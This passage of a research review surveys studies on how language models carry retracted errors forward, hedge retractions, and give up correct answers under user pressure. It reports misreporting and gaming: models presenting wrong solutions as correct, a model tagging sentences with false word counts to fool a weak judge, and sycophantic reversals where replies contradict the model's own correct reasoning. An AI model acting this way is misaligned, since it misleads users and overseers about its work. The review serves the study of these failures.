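Ding's study of corrected statements is the closest test to the human experiments. In it, the old day of a meeting still influenced most models after a correction had replaced it. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of the text, and researchers can block it for chosen passages. Blocking access to the correction increased the old day's influence in all nine models, so the corrections helped somewhat. But in six models, preventing the answer from drawing directly on the original statement made no difference. The old day lost its influence only when all later text was prevented from drawing on that statement. In these models, the withdrawn information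 had spread into the text that followed, including the correction itself.

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) found a similar persistence when users changed their minds. Eight open models had to turn a user's wishes into a database search, and the researchers hid individual mentions of a value to measure how much the model's preference depended on them. On average, hiding a value the user had since replaced had 43% as much effect as hiding the same value while it was still valid (6.31 against 14.66 on a logarithmic scale). Four turns after a change, four models depended more on the original mention of the old value than on that of the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference. The new value could also influence the models through later text, so this doesn't mean they usually acted on the old one.

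Both of these studies measured preferences between two values, whereas Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at finished work in *Clarification Is Not Correction*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests for writing, plans or code, then clarified the meaning in a later message. In one of their examples, an assistant assumes that a memo is for a board meeting, then learns that it is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes but keeps the original flattering tone.

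On coding tasks, the models acknowledged the clarification 93.5% of the time but revised their work accordingly only 86.4% of the time. On writing tasks, they acknowledged it 84.0% of the time and revised accordingly 94.3% of the time, so a model may also fix its work without saying so. Code kept more traces of the abandoned interpretation than prose did, presumably because an early assumption can determine a program's whole structure. When the researchers told the models in a small test to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request, the measured traces disappeared and the success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%. A Gemini model also did the judging, so other judges need to confirm these figures.

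None of these studies tested an assistant that retracts its own factual claim and then continues working, but together they make it likely that an error still affects later work if the assistant only retracts it. For the engineer's report, Lin and colleagues' result suggests that asking the assistant for a new draft based on the disk failure would work better than asking it to edit the old one. Reasoning may also help. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when the conversation contains their own earlier mistakes, and that this happens in larger models too. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, but none of those answers had been retracted.

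Deleting an error from the conversation may be the cleanest remedy when the mistake exists only as text, but it is risky when the model is an agent that acts on files, databases or other systems. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan. They edited the agent's history and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new model got 66% of the next entries right when given a truthful note with the wrong entry, the right value and a warning that the error was still in place, compared with 51% when given an uninformative note of the same length.

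The researchers also rewrote the history to look as if the agent had entered the right value all along, but left the wrong value in the plan. The new model got 44% right with this history, compared with 50% with the unedited one. The right value appeared in both the truthful note and the rewritten history, but only the note said that something still needed repair. The note also differed in position and apparent author, so honesty may not explain the whole difference.

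An agent that had already replaced the server's certificate would face the same problem. If someone deleted the false diagnosis from its history, the next model to work on the server would have no record of why the certificate was new or that the disk still needed attention. Pakhomov and colleagues' results support the journals' practice of marking a retracted paper instead of removing it, at least where the error has had consequences.

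### Training models to report their errors

Developers commonly train models on tasks that a program can check, rewarding them for correct results but not for admitting failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured the effects using an arithmetic game where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They started from a small model that already admitted many of its failures and trained it 20 times with the same method, changing only the random elements.

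The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the game, solving 34% to 49% of the problems, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failed attempts. In the most extreme of several further tests, the researchers saved one model halfway through training and continued training from that point ten times. The final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. Some models also presented wrong solutions as correct in 9% to 28% of the failed attempts they finished.

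The researchers found that any habit can drift in this way if training doesn't specify when it should occur. The phrase "Thanks for the question" appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of replies when there was no rule for using it. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of the 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A penalty for drifting from the starting model's behavior on failed attempts made admissions more consistent but reduced the small models' skill at the game. Most of the experiments used models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model also varied widely in how often it admitted failure, but its skill varied more than the smaller models' did. Two versions of an assistant with the same test scores may therefore differ greatly in how often they admit failure, so developers need to measure this separately.

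A more direct approach is to train models on admissions of error. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes 770 short conversations in which a model answers a factual question and the user then asks whether the answer was true. Each of the 385 questions appears twice, once with a wrong answer, which the model admits is wrong, and once with a right answer, which it confirms. The confirmations matter because a model trained only on admissions could learn to retract everything it says.

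*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has tested that keeps a model's admission of failure separate from its answer. The model completes a task and is then asked for a report, called a confession, which lists what a good answer should have achieved and whether its answer did. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure does not reduce the reward for the answer. The researchers expected this to work because telling the truth about a failure is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie.

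In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge, another model, was bad at counting. The model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that models became more likely to report their misbehavior as a failure. Results varied between tests. The confessions seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because of borderline cases.

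A confession does not by itself retract an error, because the model writes it only on request and the user learns of the error only if someone passes it on. Confessions also work less well when a model was confused than when it knowingly cut a corner, and a mistaken diagnosis of a server usually comes from confusion. Asking for a report after the answer should help with errors that a model can recognize when questioned separately, like those that Yang and Jia collected. It is unlikely to help with errors that the model would repeat in a fresh chat, as Qwen2.5-7B did with all 81 errors in Tran's study.

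## Is a hedged retraction worse than an explicit one?

If an assistant has good evidence that its claim was false, a hedged retraction is probably worse than an explicit one, because readers will keep believing more of the claim than they should. If the assistant only suspects an error, an explicit retraction overstates what it knows, and a specific hedge is more accurate. The evidence against hedging is mostly indirect. It comes from people judging labeled news headlines or reading AI answers that were hedged from the start.

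### Four messages about the certificate

Suppose the engineer's draft already blames the certificate when the assistant sees in the log that a disk failed. The assistant could send any of these messages.

| Type | Message | What the engineer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Vague hedge | "The certificate explanation may not be entirely accurate." | Something may be wrong with the diagnosis, either a detail or the whole cause. |
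| Blanket reminder | "I can make mistakes, so please check important information." | Nothing about the certificate, since the message fits any answer. |
| Explicit retraction without a replacement | "I said that an expired certificate caused the outage. That was wrong. I don't know what did." | The recommendation has lost its basis, and the cause is still unknown. |
| Explicit retraction with a replacement | "I said that an expired certificate caused the outage. That was wrong. The log shows that a disk failed." | The recommendation has lost its basis, and the log is the place to check the new cause. |

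The vague hedge is literally true but misleading. "Not entirely accurate" usually means "mostly accurate", and the engineer would expect an assistant that knew the certificate was fine to say so. The engineer would naturally conclude that the diagnosis is mostly correct.

A message should change a reader's belief only to the extent that the assistant sends it more often after false claims than after true ones. A reminder that follows every answer is equally common after both, so it shouldn't change the engineer's belief about the certificate. A careful assistant rarely writes "That was wrong" about a true claim, so those words should change the belief a lot. The message that names the disk should weaken the belief most, given the evidence that alternative explanations help.

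### "Disputed" and "rated false"

In December 2016, Facebook began putting a "Disputed" label on stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, suspected the word was too weak because it might suggest that Facebook only half believed the fact-checkers. In May 2017, they recruited 2,994 Americans online and showed most of them nine political headlines, six false and three true. For some participants, four of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". For others, the label read "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact".

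| Label on a false headline | Average accuracy rating (1 to 4) | Share who called it somewhat or very accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 29% |
| "Disputed" | 1.73 | 19% |
| "Rated false" | 1.62 | 16% |

"Disputed" lowered the average rating by 0.23 points and "Rated false" lowered it by 0.34, a statistically significant but modest difference. "Disputed" therefore had about two-thirds the effect of "Rated false".

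This is a good test of wording but a poor model of a retraction. The label appeared with the headline, so participants had no time to believe the claim or build on it. The label came from fact-checkers rather than the source of the claim, and participants gave their ratings immediately. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Clayton and colleagues note that a "Disputed" label reduced belief by 10 percentage points in their study but only 3.7 in an earlier one. They suggest that their participants may have been more alert because they had just rated other political statements for accuracy.

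Most of those headlines were probably new to the participants. Blanchar and Norris (2024), in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, tested "disputed" labels on claims that people already had strong opinions about. They showed 1,078 Americans four posts in which Donald Trump falsely alleged fraud in the 2020 presidential election, with or without Twitter's labels. Overall, the labels made no significant difference to how truthful Trump voters found the posts. But those who had doubted the fraud claims beforehand found the posts more truthful with the labels than without them, and those who knew a lot about politics showed a similar but weaker tendency.

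Blanchar and Norris advise caution about this apparent backfire, which they had not predicted. It appeared in subgroups of just 290 Trump voters. The recruitment platform also tends to supply less representative samples than some others, and a president's refusal to concede an election is an unusual setting. No group saw a label that called the posts false, so the study didn't test whether firmer wording would work better. It suggests that a weak label achieves little when people already hold the belief, which is closer to the engineer's situation than reading an unfamiliar headline is.

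### General warnings

Clayton and colleagues also showed some participants a general warning about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them. Among people who saw no labels, the warning lowered the average rating of false headlines by 0.08 points and that of true headlines by 0.12. These drops did not differ significantly, so the warning seems to have made people slightly more doubtful of headlines in general. The labels did not have this side effect. Among people who saw both the warning and some "Rated false" labels, the warning's estimated effect on true headlines was close to zero, perhaps because they used the labels to decide which headlines to doubt.

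A blanket reminder from an assistant carries a similar risk, because it may lead the engineer to doubt the correct time of the outage as much as the false cause. Readers may also stop noticing such reminders, since the same standard disclaimers appear on many kinds of AI responses (*The Transparency Trap*, 2026).

In an experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with advice from an AI. Researchers tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen and two other ways of discouraging blind trust. Each made people follow wrong advice less often in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

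All of these warnings came before or alongside the information they concerned. A reminder sent in place of a retraction comes afterward, and *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reported no known study that had tested such late warnings against the continued influence effect. The case against using a reminder as a retraction therefore rests mainly on logic. The engineer can't tell from the reminder which claim to drop.

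### Hedges in AI answers

Research on hedging by AI systems mostly covers initial answers rather than retractions, but it still helps show what readers can learn from a hedge and how they respond to one.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Answers that contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might" were wrong 64.0% of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40.2% of the time. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

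Suppose the engineer is 80% sure of the certificate explanation, which is odds of 4:1, and the assistant's vague hedge is as informative as the hedges in this study. Dividing 4 by 2.2 gives odds of about 1.8:1, or 64%. Even an engineer who reasoned perfectly would think the certificate was the most likely cause. This is only an illustration, because a hedge on a retraction may be more or less informative than one on a first answer. The figures also depend on what counts as a hedge, and the two raters agreed poorly on this until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

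People's responses depend heavily on where the hedges appear. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI system placed it out of the person's sight. In the study, 210 people in Britain took that person's role and decided whether to accept each placement. The system had picked the right piece about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one version of the system's messages.

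| What the AI's messages contained | Wrong placements accepted | Correct placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original wording | 78% | 79% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |

The precise description helped because participants could compare it with what they had asked for, even though it didn't make the system sound any less confident. Similarly, an assistant that cites the log or the certificate's expiry date gives the engineer something to check, which a hedge like "may not be entirely accurate" doesn't.

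The researchers knew which placements were wrong, so in the third version they put hedges only on errors. To someone who knew this, a hedge would be as informative as the words "this is the wrong piece", but the participants didn't know. They still accepted 34% of the placements with a hedge, compared with 59% of the same placements without one. The explicit words would presumably have lowered acceptance further, but nobody tested them.

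A real assistant has to decide for itself when to hedge, as the model did in the last version. The model's uncertainty was a poor guide, since 13 of the 42 placements it marked as uncertain were correct. Participants accepted those 13 placements 49% of the time when they were hedged, compared with 87% when they carried only the description. Poelitz and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the model's hedges did not significantly improve participants' judgment over the description alone.

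Other experiments also found that people discount hedged answers, even when the answers are correct. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. People moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of cases when the response was hedged and in 17.6% when its tone was neutral. The factual answers were all correct, so people who moved away from those answers moved away from the truth. Some had misread which position the response supported. An engineer who reads a hedged retraction could similarly fail to notice that the assistant has retracted its earlier answer.

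In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to accept AI answers that began with words like "I'm not sure, but...". In later papers, Wu and colleagues write that these hedges reduced reliance on wrong answers, while Poelitz and colleagues write that accuracy did not improve. The original abstract reports that accuracy rose, which supports Wu and colleagues' account. Hedges on first answers can therefore help, at least when enough of the answers are wrong.

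Marking uncertainty more precisely doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often. Showing uncertainty about the AI's answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertain relationships within the AI's answer led people to check less themselves, perhaps because they felt the AI had already done the checking.

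DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied something closer to a hedged correction, because the AI judged claims that people were reading. In an experiment with 2,159 Americans, some participants saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5 under 40 political headlines. When it was unsure about a false headline, it wrote phrases like "It is possible that..." and added that it had no information. Belief in these headlines was about 9 percentage points higher among people who saw the unsure verdicts than among people who saw no verdict.

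The 9-point increase may not apply to other cases, because only two false headlines received an unsure verdict and the model is now old. The increase may also have been rational. ChatGPT was unsure about 13 true headlines and only those two false ones, so anyone who noticed the pattern would have been right to treat "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true. Participants weren't told about the pattern, and new users don't know when an assistant tends to hedge either. The same mild phrase might come from an assistant that hedges everything or from one that hedges only when it has found a serious problem.

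### Why a retraction is different

The engineer sees a hedge on a first answer before any harm is done. If the system says "An expired certificate is probably the cause, but I haven't seen the logs," the engineer has a reason to check the logs before writing the report. By the time a retraction arrives, the recommendation is already in the draft. Even an explicit retraction may undo only part of a claim's effect, as in Gonçalves and colleagues' ball experiment. A hedged retraction calls for a smaller revision, and people may not make even that one in full.

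A hedge also reads differently after a firm claim. If the assistant's first message about the outage is "It may be the certificate", the engineer knows the assistant is guessing. But if the assistant first says "The certificate expired" and then "That may not be entirely accurate", the second message sounds like a small adjustment to something the assistant still believes.

None of these experiments compared a model's hedged retraction of its own claim with an explicit one. Sen and Lee had their chatbot, Drew, correct its own false health claims, but they varied who made the correction, not how firmly it was worded. A follow-up could have Drew give some users a hedged retraction and others an explicit one, then ask both groups to make a decision that depends on the claim, such as planning a diet with enough iron.

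Explicit retractions of known errors likely work better than hedged ones, but there is no good estimate of how much better they work in a conversation. Only the research on headline labels directly compares a weak verdict with a firm one. The puzzle experiment supports giving readers something specific to check, although its hedges were attached to first actions rather than to retractions. The remaining support is reasoning about what readers can infer from each kind of message.

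### When each wording is accurate

An assistant that always retracted explicitly would sometimes withdraw claims that were true. Suppose it is initially 80% sure that the certificate caused the outage, and the engineer then reports three findings. The first two are that other services with the same certificate kept running and that the log contains disk errors from just before the outage. Suppose each of these is four times as likely if the certificate was not to blame. The third is that the certificate is valid until March, which is a hundred times as likely if the certificate was not to blame. If the findings are independent, the assistant can multiply these three ratios together.

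| Evidence so far | Odds that the certificate was the cause | Chance that the claim is wrong | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first diagnosis | 4:1 | 20% | "The certificate is probably the cause." |
| Other services kept running | 1:1 | 50% | "I can no longer tell whether it was the certificate." |
| The log also shows disk errors | 1:4 | 80% | "The certificate explanation is probably wrong." |
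| The certificate is also valid until March | 1:400 | 99.8% | "The certificate explanation was wrong." |

When the claim has an 80% chance of being wrong, a flat "That was wrong" would withdraw a true claim one time in five. Once that chance reaches 99.8%, "probably wrong" would leave the engineer with a doubt that the evidence no longer supports. The table also shows that the original statement, "An expired certificate caused the outage", was too firm. The assistant could correct that before any new evidence arrives by saying it should have written "probably".

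An assistant should choose its wording by how likely the claim is to be false on all the evidence, not by how firmly it first stated the claim or how the user reacted. The exact boundaries are a matter of convention, but a reasonable set would be "wrong" above about 95%, "probably wrong" from about two-thirds to 95%, and "I cannot tell" from one-third to two-thirds. Below one-third, the assistant should keep the claim and mention the doubt. The threshold for "wrong" should be higher when dropping a true claim would be harmful, for instance if the engineer were about to stop investigating a security breach.

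Models don't yet follow such a scale reliably. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models hedged too little and used hedging words inconsistently. Readers also can't know what an assistant means by "probably", which is another reason to word a hedge like a journal's expression of concern: "The certificate explanation is probably wrong, because the log shows disk errors just before the outage. The certificate's expiry date would settle it."

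An assistant can also give firm advice when it is unsure what happened. At 50% confidence, it can still write "Take the certificate recommendation out of the report until we have checked", because an hour's wait does little harm and the engineer can easily restore the recommendation. Firm advice avoids the main danger of a vague hedge, that the engineer reads it and changes nothing.

### Hedging as a partial surrender

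A model can also partly abandon a correct answer by hedging, without openly agreeing that it was wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, looked for this in Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao. They asked each model 12,165 yes-or-no questions, first with no opinion from the user and then in a separate prompt where the user stated a belief, such as "I think the answer is No." The models could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain".

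When the user's belief was wrong, DeepSeek without reasoning changed 18.4% of its correct answers to "Uncertain" and 12.1% to the user's wrong answer. A test that counted only wrong answers would have missed the changes to "Uncertain." All three models made that change less often with reasoning.

Instructions against sycophancy sometimes made it more common. One version told the models not to go along with the user's view unless it was true, and to answer "Uncertain" if they lacked confidence or reliable information. In several settings, this reduced the share of correct answers that changed to the user's wrong answer. But in Doubao without reasoning, the share that changed to "Uncertain" rose by 9.4 percentage points, perhaps partly because the models were explicitly allowed to be uncertain.

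Not all of these shifts were concessions to the user. DeepSeek without reasoning answered "Uncertain" to 27.5% of questions when the user gave no opinion, 30.5% when the user was wrong and 29.3% when the user was right. Any stated opinion seems to have made "Uncertain" slightly more likely, even one that supported the model's answer. Some of its correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, for which "Uncertain" is more honest. The study measures how an opinion changes a model's answer to a fresh prompt, so it doesn't show how a model backs away from something it has already told the user.

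A hedge can also concede too much, by the same calculation. Suppose the certificate did expire, the assistant is 80% sure that this caused the outage, and the engineer responsible for renewing it writes only "That can't be right." If engineers object this way to 30% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of right ones, the objection is 1.5 times as likely when the diagnosis is wrong. The odds that the diagnosis is right fall from 4:1 to about 2.7:1, so the assistant should still be about 73% sure. "I can't tell what caused it" would greatly understate that confidence in response to weak evidence. An accurate reply would be "I still think the certificate is the most likely cause, but I haven't seen the logs. If you paste them in, I'll check."

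## How often do models give up a correct answer under pressure?

In tests published in 2026, the share of correct answers that a model rejected under pressure ranged from under 2% to more than half. The rate depends on the model, what the user says, how confident the model was and whether it can work through the question again. A low rate isn't always good, because some models that rarely give up correct answers also reject valid corrections. All of this evidence comes from AI systems, though the studies that examine models' internal workings or compare stages of training mostly use small open models.

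### The standard test

To measure how often models give up correct answers, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, keep the cases it gets right, and then object without offering evidence. The objection may be a neutral challenge ("Are you sure?"), a bare denial ("That can't be right") or a claim that a wrong answer is correct ("I think it was a power cut"). The researchers then ask for a final answer and count the reversals. Since the objection gave the model no reason to change its answer, they normally count a reversal as a sycophantic concession.

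In the best-known early test, the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that sycophancy was widespread in the commercial assistants of the time.

Models also change some answers when no one objects, so a good test needs a control. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation without the objection and asked for the answer again. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in this control. Without it, those changes would have looked like effects of the user's objection.

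### Rates in 2026

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated. When asked to reconsider, in a message beginning "Are you sure?", the models changed 4% (GPT-4.1) to 11% (DeepSeek V3) of their judgments, whether from right to wrong or wrong to right. When the user instead said the model was wrong and asserted the opposite, the models switched from a right judgment to a wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of all trials, or 23% to 53% of the trials where their first judgment was right. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate of the six, gave up about a quarter of its right judgments.

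These figures need some caution. People do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and o3 was right only 73.5% of the time, so models that gave way often had weak grounds for their original answers. The figures are also somewhat inconsistent, because the reversals in each direction imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points on average, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides. After a model had answered correctly, the user asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways. Averaged over the five, Grok 4.2 switched to the user's answer 11% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 24%, GPT-5.4 Mini 44%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and Mistral Small 4 54%. Across the models, a plain assertion caused the most switches, at 52%, compared with 24% when the user stressed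 their own confidence. In a smaller test with other wordings, the plain assertion was still the most effective, but the order of the weaker ones was unstable.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models. In October, it gave thirteen of them 200 engineering problems about the forces in a truss, a frame of connected bars. Each model first solved the problems. The model then saw a correct solution from a student who insisted the solution was wrong, said that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and said that being told it looked right was no use.

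| Model | Problems the model solved itself | Correct student solutions it confirmed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

On problems they had solved, models rejected the student's correct work at rates ranging from 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash). Models that are better at solving problems are evidently not always better at standing by correct work, since GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second on the former but seventh on the latter.

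The best models have clearly improved at this, but the test differs from the usual one because the models were defending a student's work rather than their own answer. If the student were telling the truth, an answer key that disagreed would also be real evidence against the work, although a model that can solve the problem can check. Apostolakis and colleagues also never asked a neutral question about correct work, so some rejections may reflect a general habit of finding fault rather than the pressure.

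### Doubts and rival answers

How often a model reverses its answer depends heavily on the kind of objection, so a single rate per model is incomplete. Huang and Zhang put 240 short moral scenarios to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some objections asserted the opposite verdict, while others disputed the model's verdict without offering another. When ten of the models were ranked by how far each type of objection moved them, the two rankings were almost unrelated (the average rank correlation was −0.01). GPT-5 mini reversed 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 3 and 15 points. The two rankings were more similar when the models had to answer yes or no. These figures measure changes of verdict rather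 than errors, because moral questions have no agreed right answer.

On factual questions, an objection usually has a stronger effect when it names a rival answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, sent small open models the same objection with and without a named answer. The models were 14 to 49.5 percentage points more likely to settle on an answer when the user named it. With Qwen2.5-3B, the share of right answers that changed to a particular wrong option rose from 18.5% to 43.5% when the user named that option. When the model was wrong and the user named the right option, corrections rose from 12.1% to 77.8%. As in Tran's trivia conversations, the model seems largely to have adopted whichever answer the user named.

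Questioning a model's answer and suggesting a different one also seem to work through different parts of the model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another. In three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they copied the output of individual heads from a conversation without a user opinion into one that included an opinion, to see which heads restored the right answer. A group of early heads carried the user's stated answer forward before the model had retrieved its own. Switching those heads off removed much of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. A bare "Are you sure?" worked through other heads, which suppressed the original answer and promoted a new one. Fixing one of these weaknesses may therefore leave the other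 in place.

The model's certainty also matters. In the moral scenarios, a stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's repeated answers had been split than when they had all agreed. But scenarios where the answers all agreed were so much more common that they still produced about half of the total effect in the most easily moved models.

### When the reasoning holds and the answer doesn't

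A reasoning model can reach the right conclusion in its trace and then give the user a different answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested for this in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. They asked a question and recorded the first answer, then objected in eight further rounds, repeating the question each time. The objections included doubt, emotional appeals, claims that experts or most people disagreed, and suggestions of a specific wrong answer. They came in random order and contained no new evidence. The whole conversation stayed in the model's context.

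In each round the researchers checked whether the final answer was right. A judge model also read the trace, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and reported which answer the trace had reached. The main measure is how often the trace still reached the right answer in the first round where the final answer changed from right to wrong. Because Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning on or off, the researchers could compare the two modes on the same questions.

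| Questions | Reasoning | Reversal rate | Trace still right at the first reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 academic subjects) | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |

In one example, the user asked where tonsillar tissue is found and then wrote "Are you sure?" In its reasoning trace, the model worked through the options again, noted that its first answer had been correct and concluded "The answer is C," but its reply gave D.

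On the general-knowledge questions, models reversed less often with reasoning on, so the table doesn't show that reasoning makes them more sycophantic. Multiplying the two columns gives rough rates. Reversals with a correct trace made up about 6% of cases with reasoning on and 4% with it off. Reversals without a correct trace made up about 6% with reasoning on and 26% with it off. Reasoning prevented most of the failures in which the working was also wrong, so reversals with a correct trace make up a larger share of those that remain. The 50% estimates are imprecise because they are based on 67 and 40 reversals.

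Li and colleagues then checked which answer letter the model was most likely to write immediately after its trace. In 84% of the mismatched cases it was the correct one, yet the full reply contained another. These errors were concentrated in rounds where the user had named a wrong option. Having the model rewrite its answer to match its trace spoiled 56% of the answers it was applied to on the general-knowledge questions and fixed only 13%. After several rounds, the trace mentions both the user's option and the right one, and the rewritten answer often used the wrong one.

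The gap isn't universal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes a separate trace, had a similar rate on MMLU-Pro (53%, from 17 reversals). The rate was 19% to 22% for Gemma 4, which the researchers ran with its reasoning written into the reply. For Qwen3-32B on school-level arithmetic, the rate was 32%, presumably because the answer is the last line of the working.

In the image questions, by contrast, the reasoning itself usually changed along with the answer. When a model had adopted the user's wrong answer, Islam and colleagues restored the reasoning it had written before the pressure and let it answer again. On mathematical problems with figures, this returned models to the correct answer in 79.2% of cases. The two studies are compatible, because in about half of Qwen3-32B's reversals the reasoning trace also no longer supported the right answer. Checking the trace will therefore catch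 some concessions but miss many.

### Why do models give way?

The most familiar explanation is that training rewards agreement. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. They often train it further on pairs of replies that people have ranked (preference training). Sharma and colleagues found that human raters, and the models trained to predict their rankings, often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply. A model trained on such rankings could learn to agree with users.

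*Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy in three open models after every stage of training. Its three benchmarks cover abandoning answers, agreeing with a user's opinions and protecting a user's self-image. After fine-tuning, each model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the rate of abandoned answers in two models and raised it in one. The fine-tuning data also contained the most sycophantic individual datasets, as measured by how strongly each activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy.

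A second study from autumn 2026 reaches a different conclusion about when in training the problem starts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of five model families and argue that sycophancy covers two behaviors. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B." Models did this straight after pretraining, and they already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to that of a stranger known to be unreliable. The other is dropping an answer when the user objects to it. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every later version dropped more answers than the pretrained model it came from, starting with the fine-tuned versions.

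The two papers report very different rates for pretrained models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that they abandoned 59% to 78% of correct answers, while Yao and colleagues mostly found 20% or less. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used free-form answers and a series of rebuttals that escalated to invented citations, while Yao and colleagues used single-letter answers and one bare objection. Some of the higher figure may also be noise, because pretrained models are erratic in conversation and the benchmark had no control without pressure. Both papers report that the behavior is present before preference training.

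### Evidence or compliance?

Yao and colleagues also separate how strongly a model favors its answer from how far a user's claim shifts it. The model's lead is the log probability it gives its own answer minus the log probability it gives the user's answer. The push is how much the user's claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

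Suppose an assistant thinks an expired certificate is four times as likely as a failed disk to have caused an outage. The certificate's lead is the natural log of 4, or about 1.4. If the user's pushback reduces that lead by 2, the odds become roughly 2:1 in favor of the disk, and the answer flips. If the assistant had started at 99:1, a lead of about 4.6, the same pushback would leave the certificate ahead at 13:1. A low reversal rate can therefore mean that a model weighs the user's claim sensibly, or only that it started out very confident. Fine-tuning and preference training made the models much more confident without a matching gain in accuracy, and a large lead makes wrong answers harder to reverse as well as right ones.

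Evidence of a given strength should thus overturn loosely held answers but not firmly held ones. The user's claim had roughly this effect when it came with the question. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer, most of the fine-tuned models gave up firm answers nearly as often as loose ones. All the fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2 switched on every answer in the fifth they held most firmly. Yao and colleagues conclude that such switching is compliance with disagreement rather than an update on evidence. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception, switching on nearly all of its loosest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

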